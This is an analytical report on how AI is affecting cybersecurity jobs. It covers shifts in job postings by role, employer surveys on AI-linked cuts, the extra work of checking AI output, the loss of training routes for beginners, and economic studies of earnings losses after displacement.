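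The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes each May's employer count the following spring, so the count for May 2026 is not yet available. A rough calculation shows how the fall in advertisements might have affected employment. The number of analysts grew by about 11,200 in the year to May 2025, and the Bureau expects about 10,000 people a year to leave the occupation over the next decade. If that many left in that year, about 21,200 must have joined. If the number joining then fell by 26%, as advertisements did, it would be about 15,600, and employment would still grow by 5,600, or 3%. Hiring would have to fall by more than half before the occupation began to shrink. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, but a fall of a quarter does not by itself mean that fewer people work in security.

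### Which roles have gained and lost

The changes in CyberSN's figures differ greatly between roles:

| Role | January–September 2026, compared with a year earlier | Third quarter of 2026, compared with the second |
|---|---|---|
| AI security engineer | +268.3% | – |
| Research roles | +26.1% | – |
| Cyber risk analyst | – | +20.2% |
| Chief information security officer | −38.9% | +19.5% |
| Security architect | – | +14.0% |
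| Application security engineer | – | +9.9% |
| Security analyst | – | −11.3% |
| Red teamer (tester who imitates a real attacker) | – | −12.4% |
| Security manager | −24.4% | – |
| Penetration tester | – | −26.6% |
| Security director | −32.5% | −38.9% |
| Security lead | −41% | – |

AI doesn't appear to have caused the yearly changes. Advertisements for chief information security officers fell from 4,632 to 2,832, and those for leads and directors also fell more than those for the average role. AI is poorly suited to replacing people in these jobs because they depend on a person being accountable. If AI had caused the fall, advertisements for analysts and testers should have fallen more than those for their managers. Employers may need fewer managers because their teams are smaller, but more likely they delayed expensive appointments or chose not to add layers of management.

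Job postings in the most recent quarter fit the effects of AI better. Postings for penetration testers fell by more than 25%, and those for red teamers and security analysts also fell, while demand for risk analysts and architects rose. AI has made the most progress in testing and sorting alerts, and has done less to replace people in deciding which risks to accept. Application security engineers, who help developers make their programs secure, might be gaining because AI finds more flaws for them to handle.

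But this is one quarter, and CyberSN warns that some of its quarterly changes came from single-month spikes. Postings for directors fell even more than those for testers, and postings for data security engineers fell 19%, which AI does not obviously explain. The evidence would be much stronger if demand for testers fell for another quarter or two while other roles held steady.

Postings in CyberSN's research category rose by 26%, but the category includes cryptography specialists as well as vulnerability researchers. Cryptography postings jumped by 72% in the third quarter because of a single month. The category accounts for only 2.3% of all postings, so the 26% rise means about 1,100 more advertisements. The rise is therefore weak evidence of growing demand for vulnerability researchers, and it has little bearing on Ptacek's forecast that AI will replace most people who look for flaws.

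AI has almost certainly caused the growth in jobs for AI security engineers, who protect AI systems and the data they use, but there are still few of these jobs. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that a SANS executive found more than 2,500 openings on job sites in March 2026. If CyberSN's total for the year were also around 2,500, a 268% rise would mean about 1,800 more postings than the year before, while security postings overall fell by 84,000.

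Compliance has gained the most over a longer period. Governance, risk and compliance roles rose from 9.4% of postings in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026. The number of these postings grew by about a third, while postings for defensive roles, such as security analysts and engineers, fell by about a quarter. New regulation is the most likely explanation. SANS, which trains and certifies security staff, found that 54% of organisations had created specialist roles to meet compliance requirements.

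SANS reports that the share of organisations whose hiring was affected by regulation rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026. This rise deserves less weight because two results in the full report, *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), seem inconsistent. When asked which regulations had affected hiring, 38% of respondents chose "no impact", but when asked how much regulation had affected it, only 5% chose "none". Perhaps only some respondents answered the second question.

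### What employers say about AI

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda published a survey of 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries. As Pogorelec (2026), in *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*, reports, 56% said their organisations had experienced workforce reductions linked to AI. Entry-level and higher-level roles were equally affected. Among the 200 Australian respondents, according to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026), 64% reported reductions, 45% of them in entry-level roles and 33% in senior ones. (These shares are of all Australian respondents, so some reported both.)

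This does not mean that AI has eliminated half of all security jobs. Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so an organisation that lost one person counts the same as one that lost 50. Suppose every organisation has 20 security staff, and each person has a 4% chance of losing a job to AI. The share of organisations that lose at least one person is

1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup> ≈ 56%.

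Employers often cut several people at once, so 56% of organisations could report cuts even if the average loss were much higher than 4%. The survey results are consistent with either a low or a high average loss. The survey also has no fixed period, and managers may count a post they left empty as a reduction.

SANS found a much lower figure in its survey of 947 people, mostly security leaders, which it published in spring 2026. Only 16% said AI was reducing headcount, although the chart in the full report gives 18%. Respondents could choose up to three effects of AI, so some who had cut staff may have chosen other effects instead. Nearly half chose less time spent on manual analysis, and about as many chose automated workflows.

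Two other SANS figures are not clear evidence of job losses. SANS reports that AI had affected team size and structure at 74% of organisations, but it measured only the size of the effect, not whether teams grew or shrank. The most common answer was "slight". SANS also says that security analysts "lead reductions" at 32%, but the chart behind that number is titled "Roles Where AI Is Changing Task Composition". An analyst who now checks an AI system's conclusions instead of reading every alert would fit that description even if nobody lost a job.

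Barracuda's 56% could be higher than SANS's 16% partly because cuts increased during 2026, since Barracuda published about seven months later. But different questions and samples could easily explain most of the difference.

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports that 24% of survey respondents saw layoffs in 2025, down one percentage point from 2024. The survey counted layoffs for any reason. The share was 32% at organisations with at least 10,000 staff and 17% at those with fewer than 100. A larger team has more chances of losing at least one person, so this difference doesn't show that staff at large organisations are more likely to be laid off.

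Layoffs did not rise as AI spread. In ISC2's survey, 28% of respondents' teams had built AI tools into their work by summer 2025 and 19% were testing them, yet slightly fewer respondents reported layoffs than a year earlier. A comparison of layoffs at organisations with and without AI tools would have been more informative, but ISC2 did not publish one. Its figures also predate the much stronger models of 2026.

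Many practitioners expect larger cuts. CyberEdge Group (2026) found that 80% of security professionals think AI will significantly reduce the number of people needed to do their current work, and 46% of that group expect this within two years. These forecasts come from people who do not necessarily make hiring decisions. In ISC2's study, 87% said there would always be a need for security professionals, which is compatible with expecting fewer of them to be needed.

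Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026) found in *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* that 40% of organisations considered themselves understaffed in cybersecurity. The sample was 400 managers and professionals involved in hiring and training, according to the Linux Foundation's *Greatest Obstacle for AI Adoption and Innovation is a Security Readiness Crisis* (2026). An understaffed organisation can still cut jobs if its budget shrinks faster than its workload.

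Most of these surveys come from organisations that sell something to their respondents. SANS and the Linux Foundation sell training, and ISC2 sells certifications. All three conclude that employers should worry more about skills shortages than staff shortages, which is also a reason to buy courses and certificates. Barracuda sells security products and recommends combining AI with human expertise. The findings may still be accurate, but simple counts, such as ISC2's layoff figures, deserve more weight than the sponsors' explanations of them.

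### Layoffs at security companies

CrowdStrike is the clearest example of a security company linking job cuts to AI. In May 2025 it said in a US securities filing that it would cut about 500 jobs, or 5% of its staff, at a cost of $36 million to $53 million. George Kurtz, the chief executive, wrote to employees that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and helps the company develop products faster. CrowdStrike also said it would keep hiring engineers and people who work with customers.

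The filing is good evidence for the number of jobs and the cost, but only management could know how much AI influenced the decision. CrowdStrike also had other reasons to save money. Its revenue was growing by more than 20% a year, but it had just reported a quarterly loss of about $92 million, partly because of its faulty update of July 2024. Investors also tend to prefer an explanation that mentions AI to one that mentions a costly mistake. Kurtz's letter said that AI made sales and office work more efficient, so many of the people who left may not have been security practitioners.

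Other cuts had little to do with AI. Sophos, a British security company, dismissed about 6% of its staff in February 2025 after buying a competitor, Secureworks, because the merged company had two people for some jobs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and essential services, lost about a third of its staff in 2025 as the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce. Roughly 1,000 people left, twice as many as CrowdStrike cut, and many of them were experienced workers who then competed for private-sector jobs.

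### Other explanations for weaker hiring

Tight budgets were already limiting hiring before AI could do much security work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cited LinkedIn data showing that new security job postings were falling in the United States, Singapore and France around 2024. CyberSN's count of postings also fell by 10% between the first nine months of 2023 and the same period in 2024. In ISC2's studies, the share of organisations that cut their security budgets rose from 30% in 2023 to 37% in 2024 and was 36% in 2025.

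Budget cuts and AI partly overlap as causes of job losses. The Wall Street Journal reports that many security chiefs with flat budgets are moving money from staff to automated tools. When Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders in May 2026 to choose up to three investment priorities for the next two years, 36% picked defences that use AI and 25% picked people. If a manager with a fixed budget buys an AI tool instead of replacing an analyst who leaves, both the budget and the tool have contributed to the loss of that job. The tool's share is larger if it does the analyst's work well than if nobody does that work any more.

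**Outsourcing** moves jobs instead of removing them, at least at first. In ISC2's study, 20% of respondents said their organisations outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 17% said they hired temporary contractors. CyberSN found that contract work rose from 7.8% to 9.2% of postings in a year, and from 5.2% to 9.7% in offensive security, which includes penetration testing. Companies that want one penetration test a year may increasingly decide they don't need a permanent tester.

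When a bank replaces its own analysts with a monitoring service, the service has to hire too, but total postings can still fall because the service can spread each analyst over many clients and may rely heavily on AI. Arctic Wolf, which sells such a service, says its AI agents now resolve 60% of customers' investigations without a person, according to Information Age. The bank would describe its cuts as outsourcing, even if part of the saving came from AI at the supplier. Jobs that move to India or Poland would also disappear from the US and G7 counts.

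**Interest rates** explain the pattern poorly. The US central bank stopped raising them in July 2023, began lowering them in September 2024 and lowered them again in late 2025, while security postings were falling. Rates affect hiring with a delay, so they may have contributed to the weak market of 2024, but they don't easily explain a sharp drop a year after they began to fall. The wider US economy was not in recession either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026, though employers added only 57,000 jobs that month.

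**Over-hiring** fits the timing best. Employers advertised 27% more security jobs in the year to September 2025 than in the year before. Many of them presumably filled the posts and then had less need to advertise. By the summer of 2025, ISC2 found that the share of respondents who said their team had the right number of people had risen from 30% to 34%, and the share who said it had too many had risen from 2% to 4%. Security layoffs were among the most common in cloud services (reported by 33% of respondents) and hardware and software development (31%), where employers had hired heavily during the pandemic. They were least common in education (11%). Technology companies also tend to adopt AI first, so AI could also explain their layoffs. But car makers (29%) and aerospace companies (31%) had similar rates, and neither is known for adopting AI especially early.

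### How much of the fall could be due to AI?

The 26% fall overstates the effect AI could have had, because most of it reverses the 2025 boom. Postings fell by only 3.7% between 2024 and 2026, but this may understate AI's effect, since demand for security would probably have grown in the meantime. Without AI, postings might have grown by 7.6% a year, the rate Futurum forecasts for security spending. Employers would then have posted about 283,600 jobs in the first nine months of 2026, but they actually posted 17% fewer.

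The 17% shortfall includes any effects of flat budgets, outsourcing and employers having already filled posts during the boom, as well as AI. AI could account for almost none of it or more than half. The estimate also depends on the assumed growth rate: the shortfall would be 3.7% with no growth and 23% with growth of 12% a year, the upper end of what security chiefs told the consultancy BCG.

It is much more certain that some security staff have lost their jobs because of AI. Managers report this in both the Barracuda and the SANS surveys, and they have no strong reason to invent it. But neither survey measured how many people lost their jobs, so the loss could be 1% of security jobs or 10%. Official figures for 2026 should narrow that range, although they will show only the change in employment, not its cause.

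## How does the work change for security staff who keep their jobs?

Most security staff still have their jobs, but many now spend more of the day checking AI's work. People used to learn how to check such work by doing it themselves, and AI is taking over the routine tasks they learned from.

### What AI users report

In May 2026 ISC2 surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Its report, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), found that 63% spent more time reviewing AI output than a year earlier, and 65% spent more time deciding when to trust it. Hands-on work changed little overall, with 35% doing less of it, 32% doing more and 33% noticing no change.

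Half of respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when AI's advice leads to a wrong outcome. Another 21% said accountability depends on how serious the matter is, and 18% said responsibility is unclear or nobody has it. Yet 24% said they often have to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it.

According to ISC2, 89% of respondents have seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes. That figure includes everyone who answered a question about accountability, except those who said this had not happened yet. Some of the people counted may have been describing their employer's policy rather than something they had seen. The figure also doesn't measure how often AI goes wrong, since someone who saw one mistake in a year counts the same as someone who saw one a day.

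AI reduced work-related stress for 48% of survey respondents and increased it for 32%. Among those whose stress increased, 74% spent more time reviewing AI output, compared with 57% of those whose stress fell. The extra reviewing may cause the stress, but overwork could easily increase both.

Of the respondents, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, and 53% said it was creating new kinds of entry-level jobs. At least 9% must have said both, and both could be true. For example, an employer that replaces ten people who sort alerts with two who supervise an AI system creates a new kind of job but employs eight fewer people.

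The survey included only people who still worked in security and used AI, so it left out people who had lost their jobs, graduates who never found one, and staff whose employers had tried AI and given up on it. ISC2's (2026) press release quotes its chief executive as saying that AI "is not replacing cybersecurity professionals", but a survey of people who still have jobs could hardly have found otherwise. The CyberEdge survey, in which most respondents expected AI to reduce the number of people needed, was not limited to AI users.

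The survey doesn't show a trend either, because the previous year's survey included people who did not use AI and asked about hiring in general. In that survey, ISC2 (2025) asked 436 professionals about AI, and 44% saw no effect on hiring, according to Help Net Security's *As AI tools take hold in cybersecurity, entry-level jobs could shrink*. In 2026, only 19% reported little or no effect on entry-level roles.

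### What the checking involves

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes an AI assistant for a university's security operations centre (SOC), where two of the researchers worked as analysts for 14 months. The assistant follows the analysts' routine. It looks up the suspicious address in an alert, finds the machine that contacted it, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report. It can't change anything on the network, and an analyst has to close each case.

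Six analysts used the assistant on 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in 67%. They deleted its recommended action in about a third of cases.

Many of these disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant marked 40 cases as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those were the same alert, which goes off when someone uses a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew students often do this.

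The assistant also once named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or in any of its searches. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on each case. The figure is rough because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and because the analysts chose which cases to give the assistant. One analyst estimated 8 minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one, but took a median of 21 minutes with the assistant, and so may have saved no time.

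By the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," but nobody tested how well that analyst could still work without it.

Checking can also overwhelm people. Until early 2026 the maintainers of curl, a networking program used by billions of devices, paid rewards to anyone who reported a security flaw. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, as people sent in flaws that AI had made up. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find a real flaw, compared with about seven before. AI-assisted reports have since become much better, but this has not reduced the reading, and curl's founder now describes spending several hours a day on good reports.

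### Why supervising a machine is hard

Long before language models, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why such jobs are harder than they look. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was concerned with people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
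2. People lose skills they don't use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner.
3. The machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, and whoever takes over then needs more skill than normal operation requires.
4. That person also lacks a feel for what is going on. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get one.
5. Automation therefore leaves people with a task that only someone still doing the work by hand could do well.

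Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. If an AI system wrongly closes one alert in 500 and an analyst reviews 100 of its decisions a day, the analyst will see, on average, one mistake a week. Reading varied reports is less dull than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly, but the analyst has little reason to expect the next report to be wrong.

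If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, the staff can't reliably judge whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge calls checking such decisions "an impossible task".

The first people to supervise a new machine can rely on what they learned from doing the work themselves, but Bainbridge reported a concern that later operators would lack this experience. The university analysts were still in the first group. Managers gave the assistant only to people with at least six months in the job, so that they would notice its mistakes. Those analysts knew what was normal on their network partly because they had closed so many cases by hand.

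Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general problem-solving. The better the automation works, the less practice people get on the job and the more training they need.

A security analyst usually has minutes or hours to respond, rather than the seconds a chemical plant operator may have, and can look at the evidence again. But an intruder tries to look normal, which can make an attack harder to spot than a broken valve. Happe and colleagues add that an attacker may manipulate the AI system itself, and that an analyst who is out of practice may not be able to step in.

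### Have researchers measured a loss of skill?

No one seems to have measured whether security staff lose skills when they use AI. Happe and colleagues argue that this will happen, but the evidence they cite comes from other fields, such as medicine.

The closest parallel to sorting alerts is a study of doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started to use AI for some examinations. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that doctors found a growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

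If the doctors' skill explains the whole difference, they missed about a fifth of the cases they would once have caught. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for doubt. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. If the later patients were healthier, the doctors would have found fewer growths even if their skill had not declined.

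Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers who were learning Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used. One group completed two tasks with an AI assistant and the other without, and both then took a quiz (InfoQ, 2026). The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67% (Techzine, *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*). The AI users' average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though news reports often describe the gap as 17%.

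Based on the figures in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments if AI made no difference. The AI users were also not significantly faster. The Decoder suggests that the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been keener to learn in the first place. The quiz also came after a single session, so the results can't establish what happens over several years.

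The doctors may have lost a skill they already had, while the programmers learned less of a new one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rely on agents from the start may never learn enough to take over when the agents fail. In security, that would probably be harder to fix than rustiness in an experienced analyst, who at least has skills to recover. Practitioners in ISC2's 2026 survey were divided on whether this is happening, with 37% saying AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% saying it had not.

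### Who pays to train beginners?

Employers have long had a reason not to train people in skills that are useful at other companies. As the economist Gary Becker's analysis in the 1960s showed, a rival can hire the worker after the training, and the employer that paid for it gets nothing back.

Professions paid for training by having beginners do routine work while they learned. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The firm recovers the cost of training before the lawyer is experienced enough to leave.

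Here is how the same bargain might look in a SOC, with invented figures for one year:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's pay | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Senior staff's time spent teaching | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of closing the same alerts without the trainee | $95,000 | $15,000 |
| Employer's gain or loss from the trainee | +$5,000 | −$75,000 |

Before AI, the trainee's routine work just about covers the cost of employing and training them. After AI, the employer would lose $5,000 a year even if the trainee were unpaid.

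The employer might still accept the loss in order to have a good analyst later. Suppose a trained analyst is worth $130,000 a year and earns $115,000. The employer would need five years to recover its $75,000. A rival that had trained nobody could offer the analyst $125,000 after the first year and still gain $5,000 a year. Ross similarly argues that a beginner's salary in security is an investment the employer loses if the person leaves, while an AI tool could pay off at once. Each employer therefore saves money by hiring experienced people and training none, but if they all do so, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire.

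AI also gives employers a reason to train staff, because it can make experts more valuable. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models apprenticeship using an "expertise leverage ratio", which is the value of a trained person working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, employers shorten training because AI already supplies much of what the expert could teach, and further progress in AI may end training altogether.

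For example, suppose AI alone does security work worth $50,000 a year, and a trained analyst using AI does work worth $200,000. The ratio is 4, and training is safe. If AI alone improves to $100,000 and the analyst's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and training is at risk. Nobody knows the ratio for security, and it probably differs between specialisms. It seems more likely to stay high in incident response, where experience of a particular business matters, than in sorting alerts.

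*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside experts, and the best experts have more applicants than places. Beginners have no money to pay for those places, so they offer their labour instead. When AI makes that labour less valuable, the best experts take on fewer beginners. The others learn from weaker mentors and later pass on what they learned. Output rises at first, but growth can slow even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, so counting those jobs may not reveal the damage.

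In security, a graduate who would once have joined a leading incident response firm might instead become the only security person at a small company. Ide's model probably exaggerates the harm, because it assumes that beginners become exactly as skilled as their mentors. Its result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more beginners than before.

### Could beginners learn another way?

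*The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that once AI does the routine work, people will become experts only by doing the tasks it can't do. Employers would have to give beginners some of these tasks from the start and accept worse results for a while. Managers seem somewhat open to hiring juniors for such work. In a survey reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks required judgement than when they were standardised. Their answers may not match how they would hire with a real budget.

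In a gentler version, beginners supervise and correct AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a career for call-centre staff, who would move from handling calls to checking quality and then to designing the AI's conversations. It leaves open whether employers would pay for this or hire fewer juniors. Beginners might also learn little this way, since the people in the programming experiment who handed the work to AI learned the least.

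Security work is well suited to simulated practice. Companies already use practice networks, and Tsegai and colleagues knew the right answer to every alert in their test of AI agents. A trainee who wrongly closed one of those alerts could find out immediately, which seldom happens in a real SOC. Teachers could also plant mistakes in an AI system's reports for trainees to find. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes weekly exercises of this kind for students, but nobody has yet shown that they are enough. Pilots' manual flying skills declined despite far more training than such a course would provide.

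Employers also earn nothing when trainees work on simulated alerts, so this kind of training increases their loss. Trainees might have to pay for it themselves, as many airline pilots do.

Singh and colleagues list measures employers can take, such as requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, or having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Employers then lose only part of the time AI would have saved. The researchers' model suggests that competition for staff can make this worthwhile if workers choose employers partly for what they will learn there. But employers would then tend to invest most in people who are already fairly skilled, which doesn't help beginners much.

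An AI tutor could work for security trainees if its designers made it withhold answers. In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems, but then scored 17% lower than their classmates in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, though it didn't raise exam scores. In the SOC example, a tutor that replaced all the teaching by senior staff would save $20,000, but the employer would still lose $55,000 on each trainee.

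If AI can do senior work by the time today's beginners are ready for it, employers will lose nothing by not training them. The shortage of experienced people that Ross predicts would come around 2030. AI may outperform the experts by then, so the shortage may never happen, or may happen just before AI makes it irrelevant.

The need for experts could also shrink without disappearing. Suppose a bank has ten serious security incidents a year, AI mishandles one in ten of them, and an expert saves $500,000 each time by stepping in. The expert is worth $500,000 a year to the bank. If AI improves until it mishandles one in a hundred, the expert's value falls to $50,000 a year, which is less than a salary, but four or five banks could share an expert. Bainbridge's argument implies that this expert would need more training than today's responders, because real emergencies would provide so little practice.

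Employers who stop training beginners will need years to produce new experts if progress in AI then stalls. If they keep training people and AI overtakes the trainees, the employers will have wasted some money, but the beginners will have spent the start of their careers learning an occupation that no longer needs them.

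## What happens to workers who lose an occupation to automation?

Most people who lose a long-held job find another, but it usually pays less, and the difference can last for decades. How much they lose depends on how the work disappears. A company may close its security operations centre (SOC) and dismiss everyone at once. Employers across a country may stop replacing analysts who leave, so the occupation shrinks over twenty years. Or a firm may buy an AI tool and keep most of its team.

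### Sudden layoffs

Economists use the term "displaced workers" for people who lose a job through no fault of their own, as in a mass layoff or plant closure. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used earnings records for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers to study people who had spent at least six years at firms that then cut much of their workforce, mostly in the early and mid-1980s.

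Researchers compared displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs, because a worker's pay would normally have risen over time. Suppose two people each earn $50,000. One loses the job and earns $45,000 five years later, while the other stays and earns $55,000. By then, the job loss is costing the first person $10,000 a year rather than $5,000.

Measured this way, workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year. Their earnings began to fall before they left their jobs, presumably because struggling firms cut hours or pay first. The losses varied little by age or sex, and more by local job market and former industry.

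Workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1980s fared unusually badly. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) found that mass layoffs in Connecticut reduced workers' earnings by more than 30% at first and by as much as 15% six years later.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare men who left shrinking firms with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and for the next two. The men who left were 50 or younger, had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more staff, and left when it was shrinking by at least 30%. Those who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, and about 10% less ten to twenty years later. In recessions, the loss was 39% in the first year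 and still 15% to 20% in the second decade.

Davis and von Wachter added up these losses over 20 years as a present value, which gives less weight to money lost further in the future. At their discount rate of 5% a year, $10,000 lost ten years from now counts as about $6,100. The total depended heavily on the national unemployment rate when the man lost his job:

| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of former pay | Share of expected earnings lost |
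|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Men lost an average of 1.4 years' pay when unemployment was below 6% and 2.8 years' pay when it was 8% or more. Across all years, men lost an average of 1.7 years' pay and women 1.5.

Von Wachter and two other economists tested whether the estimated losses arise because employers dismiss their least productive staff, who would have earned less anyway. They compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. This comparison doesn't depend on whom the employer chose to dismiss, and it gave very similar results. The choice of comparison group matters somewhat more. The estimated loss falls by about a quarter if that group includes people who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs.

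### Slow decline of an occupation

People lose much less when their occupation shrinks gradually. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed 877,324 Swedish workers, aged 25 to 36 in 1985, until 2013. It counted an occupation as declining if US employment in it fell by at least 25% between the mid-1980s and 2016, as happened to typists, telephone operators and welders. The study used US figures partly because they cover narrower occupations, which separates typists, whose numbers fell, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Swedish employment in the same occupations also fell behind.

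Edin and colleagues first compared people in declining occupations with others of the same sex and similar age, education, earnings and home county. Those in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years and spent about six months less in work. When the researchers also limited the comparison to similar occupations and industries, the loss was about 2% of earnings and two months of work. Both comparisons probably overstate the harm, because the same technologies are likely to have raised pay in other occupations, including those of the comparison group.

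A shrinking occupation harms workers less than a layoff does, partly because employers can let older workers retire and hire fewer beginners. Workers also have time to find other work while they still have a job. Only 29% of the sample were in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and starting in a declining occupation reduced that chance by about 11 percentage points.

Edin and colleagues found that the lowest-paid third of workers within an occupation lost more than the average, at 8% to 11% of their earnings. The simplest theory of job choice predicts the opposite. The best typists should lose most because their pay has the furthest to fall, whereas the worst typists could earn nearly as much as cashiers. Edin and colleagues attribute their finding to the difficulty of changing occupation, which can involve months of searching, and to more able people finding a place in the new occupation sooner.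 Weaker workers often move only after losing their jobs.

By this reasoning, analysts who already earn less than their colleagues would be at greatest risk, even if AI did the same share of everyone's work. But security may not resemble the Swedish case. Edin and colleagues warn that machine learning could make occupations shrink faster, and that the declines they studied largely spared the most skilled occupations. People who have invested heavily in skills for one profession could lose more. Sweden also has strong unions and generous support for people changing jobs, though their less precise estimates of losses in the United States were similarly modest.

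### Automation at the worker's own firm

*What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) examines how an employer's decision to automate affects its workers. It uses a survey in which Dutch firms reported their spending on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. It counts a firm as automating in a year when this spending, as a share of the firm's costs, was at least three times its usual level.

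Firms that automate tend to be growing faster than others, so comparing their workers with those at other firms would hide harm from automation. In an earlier draft, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by comparing people who had worked for at least three years at an automating firm with similar people at firms that would automate five or more years later. Both groups worked for the kind of firm that automates.

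Workers at the automating firms lost a total of 9% of one year's pay over five years. The draft put the loss at 10%, or about 4,000 euros, of which unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 600. They also became more likely to leave, and in the fifth year 12.5% of those still at their firm left, compared with 8.8% in the other group. Older workers and those at small firms lost more, and some retired early. People hired within the previous three years had no measurable loss.

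Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to time out of work, since daily pay did not clearly fall. But the average worker spent only about 13 more days without a job over the five years, less than 4% of a year. Some of the loss may therefore have come from a fall in daily pay too small for the researchers to detect.

The average loss of 9% of one year's pay understates the loss for workers who left, because it includes those who stayed. If automation caused ten of every 100 long-serving workers to leave and cost the other 90 nothing, the ten would each lose 90% of a year's pay. That is not far from what Americans lose in the first five years after a mass layoff. Workers at automating firms were less likely to lose their jobs than those at firms making mass layoffs, but those who did may have lost almost as much pay.

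The effect on workers also depends on whose tasks the machine does. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied Dutch firms that adopted robots between 2009 and 2020. Workers who did routine or replaceable tasks had lower earnings and were less likely to be employed, while colleagues in other jobs gained. About half of these effects disappeared once the economists accounted for firms that adopted robots already hiring people with better prospects, especially for the jobs that robots don't do. A similar split in security might leave alert analysts worse off and the engineers who run the AI system better off.

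Even technology that helps an occupation can hurt some of its members. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compares the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that replace labour from those that make it more useful. In US earnings records, people exposed to labour-replacing technologies had slower earnings growth and were more likely to lose their jobs. Technologies that made labour more useful increased an occupation's total employment and pay, but reduced the earnings growth of its older and highly paid members. Similarly, a tool that lets a beginner investigate a break-in as well as someone with fifteen years' experience could create more jobs for incident responders but slow the earnings growth of the most experienced.

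### Why the losses last

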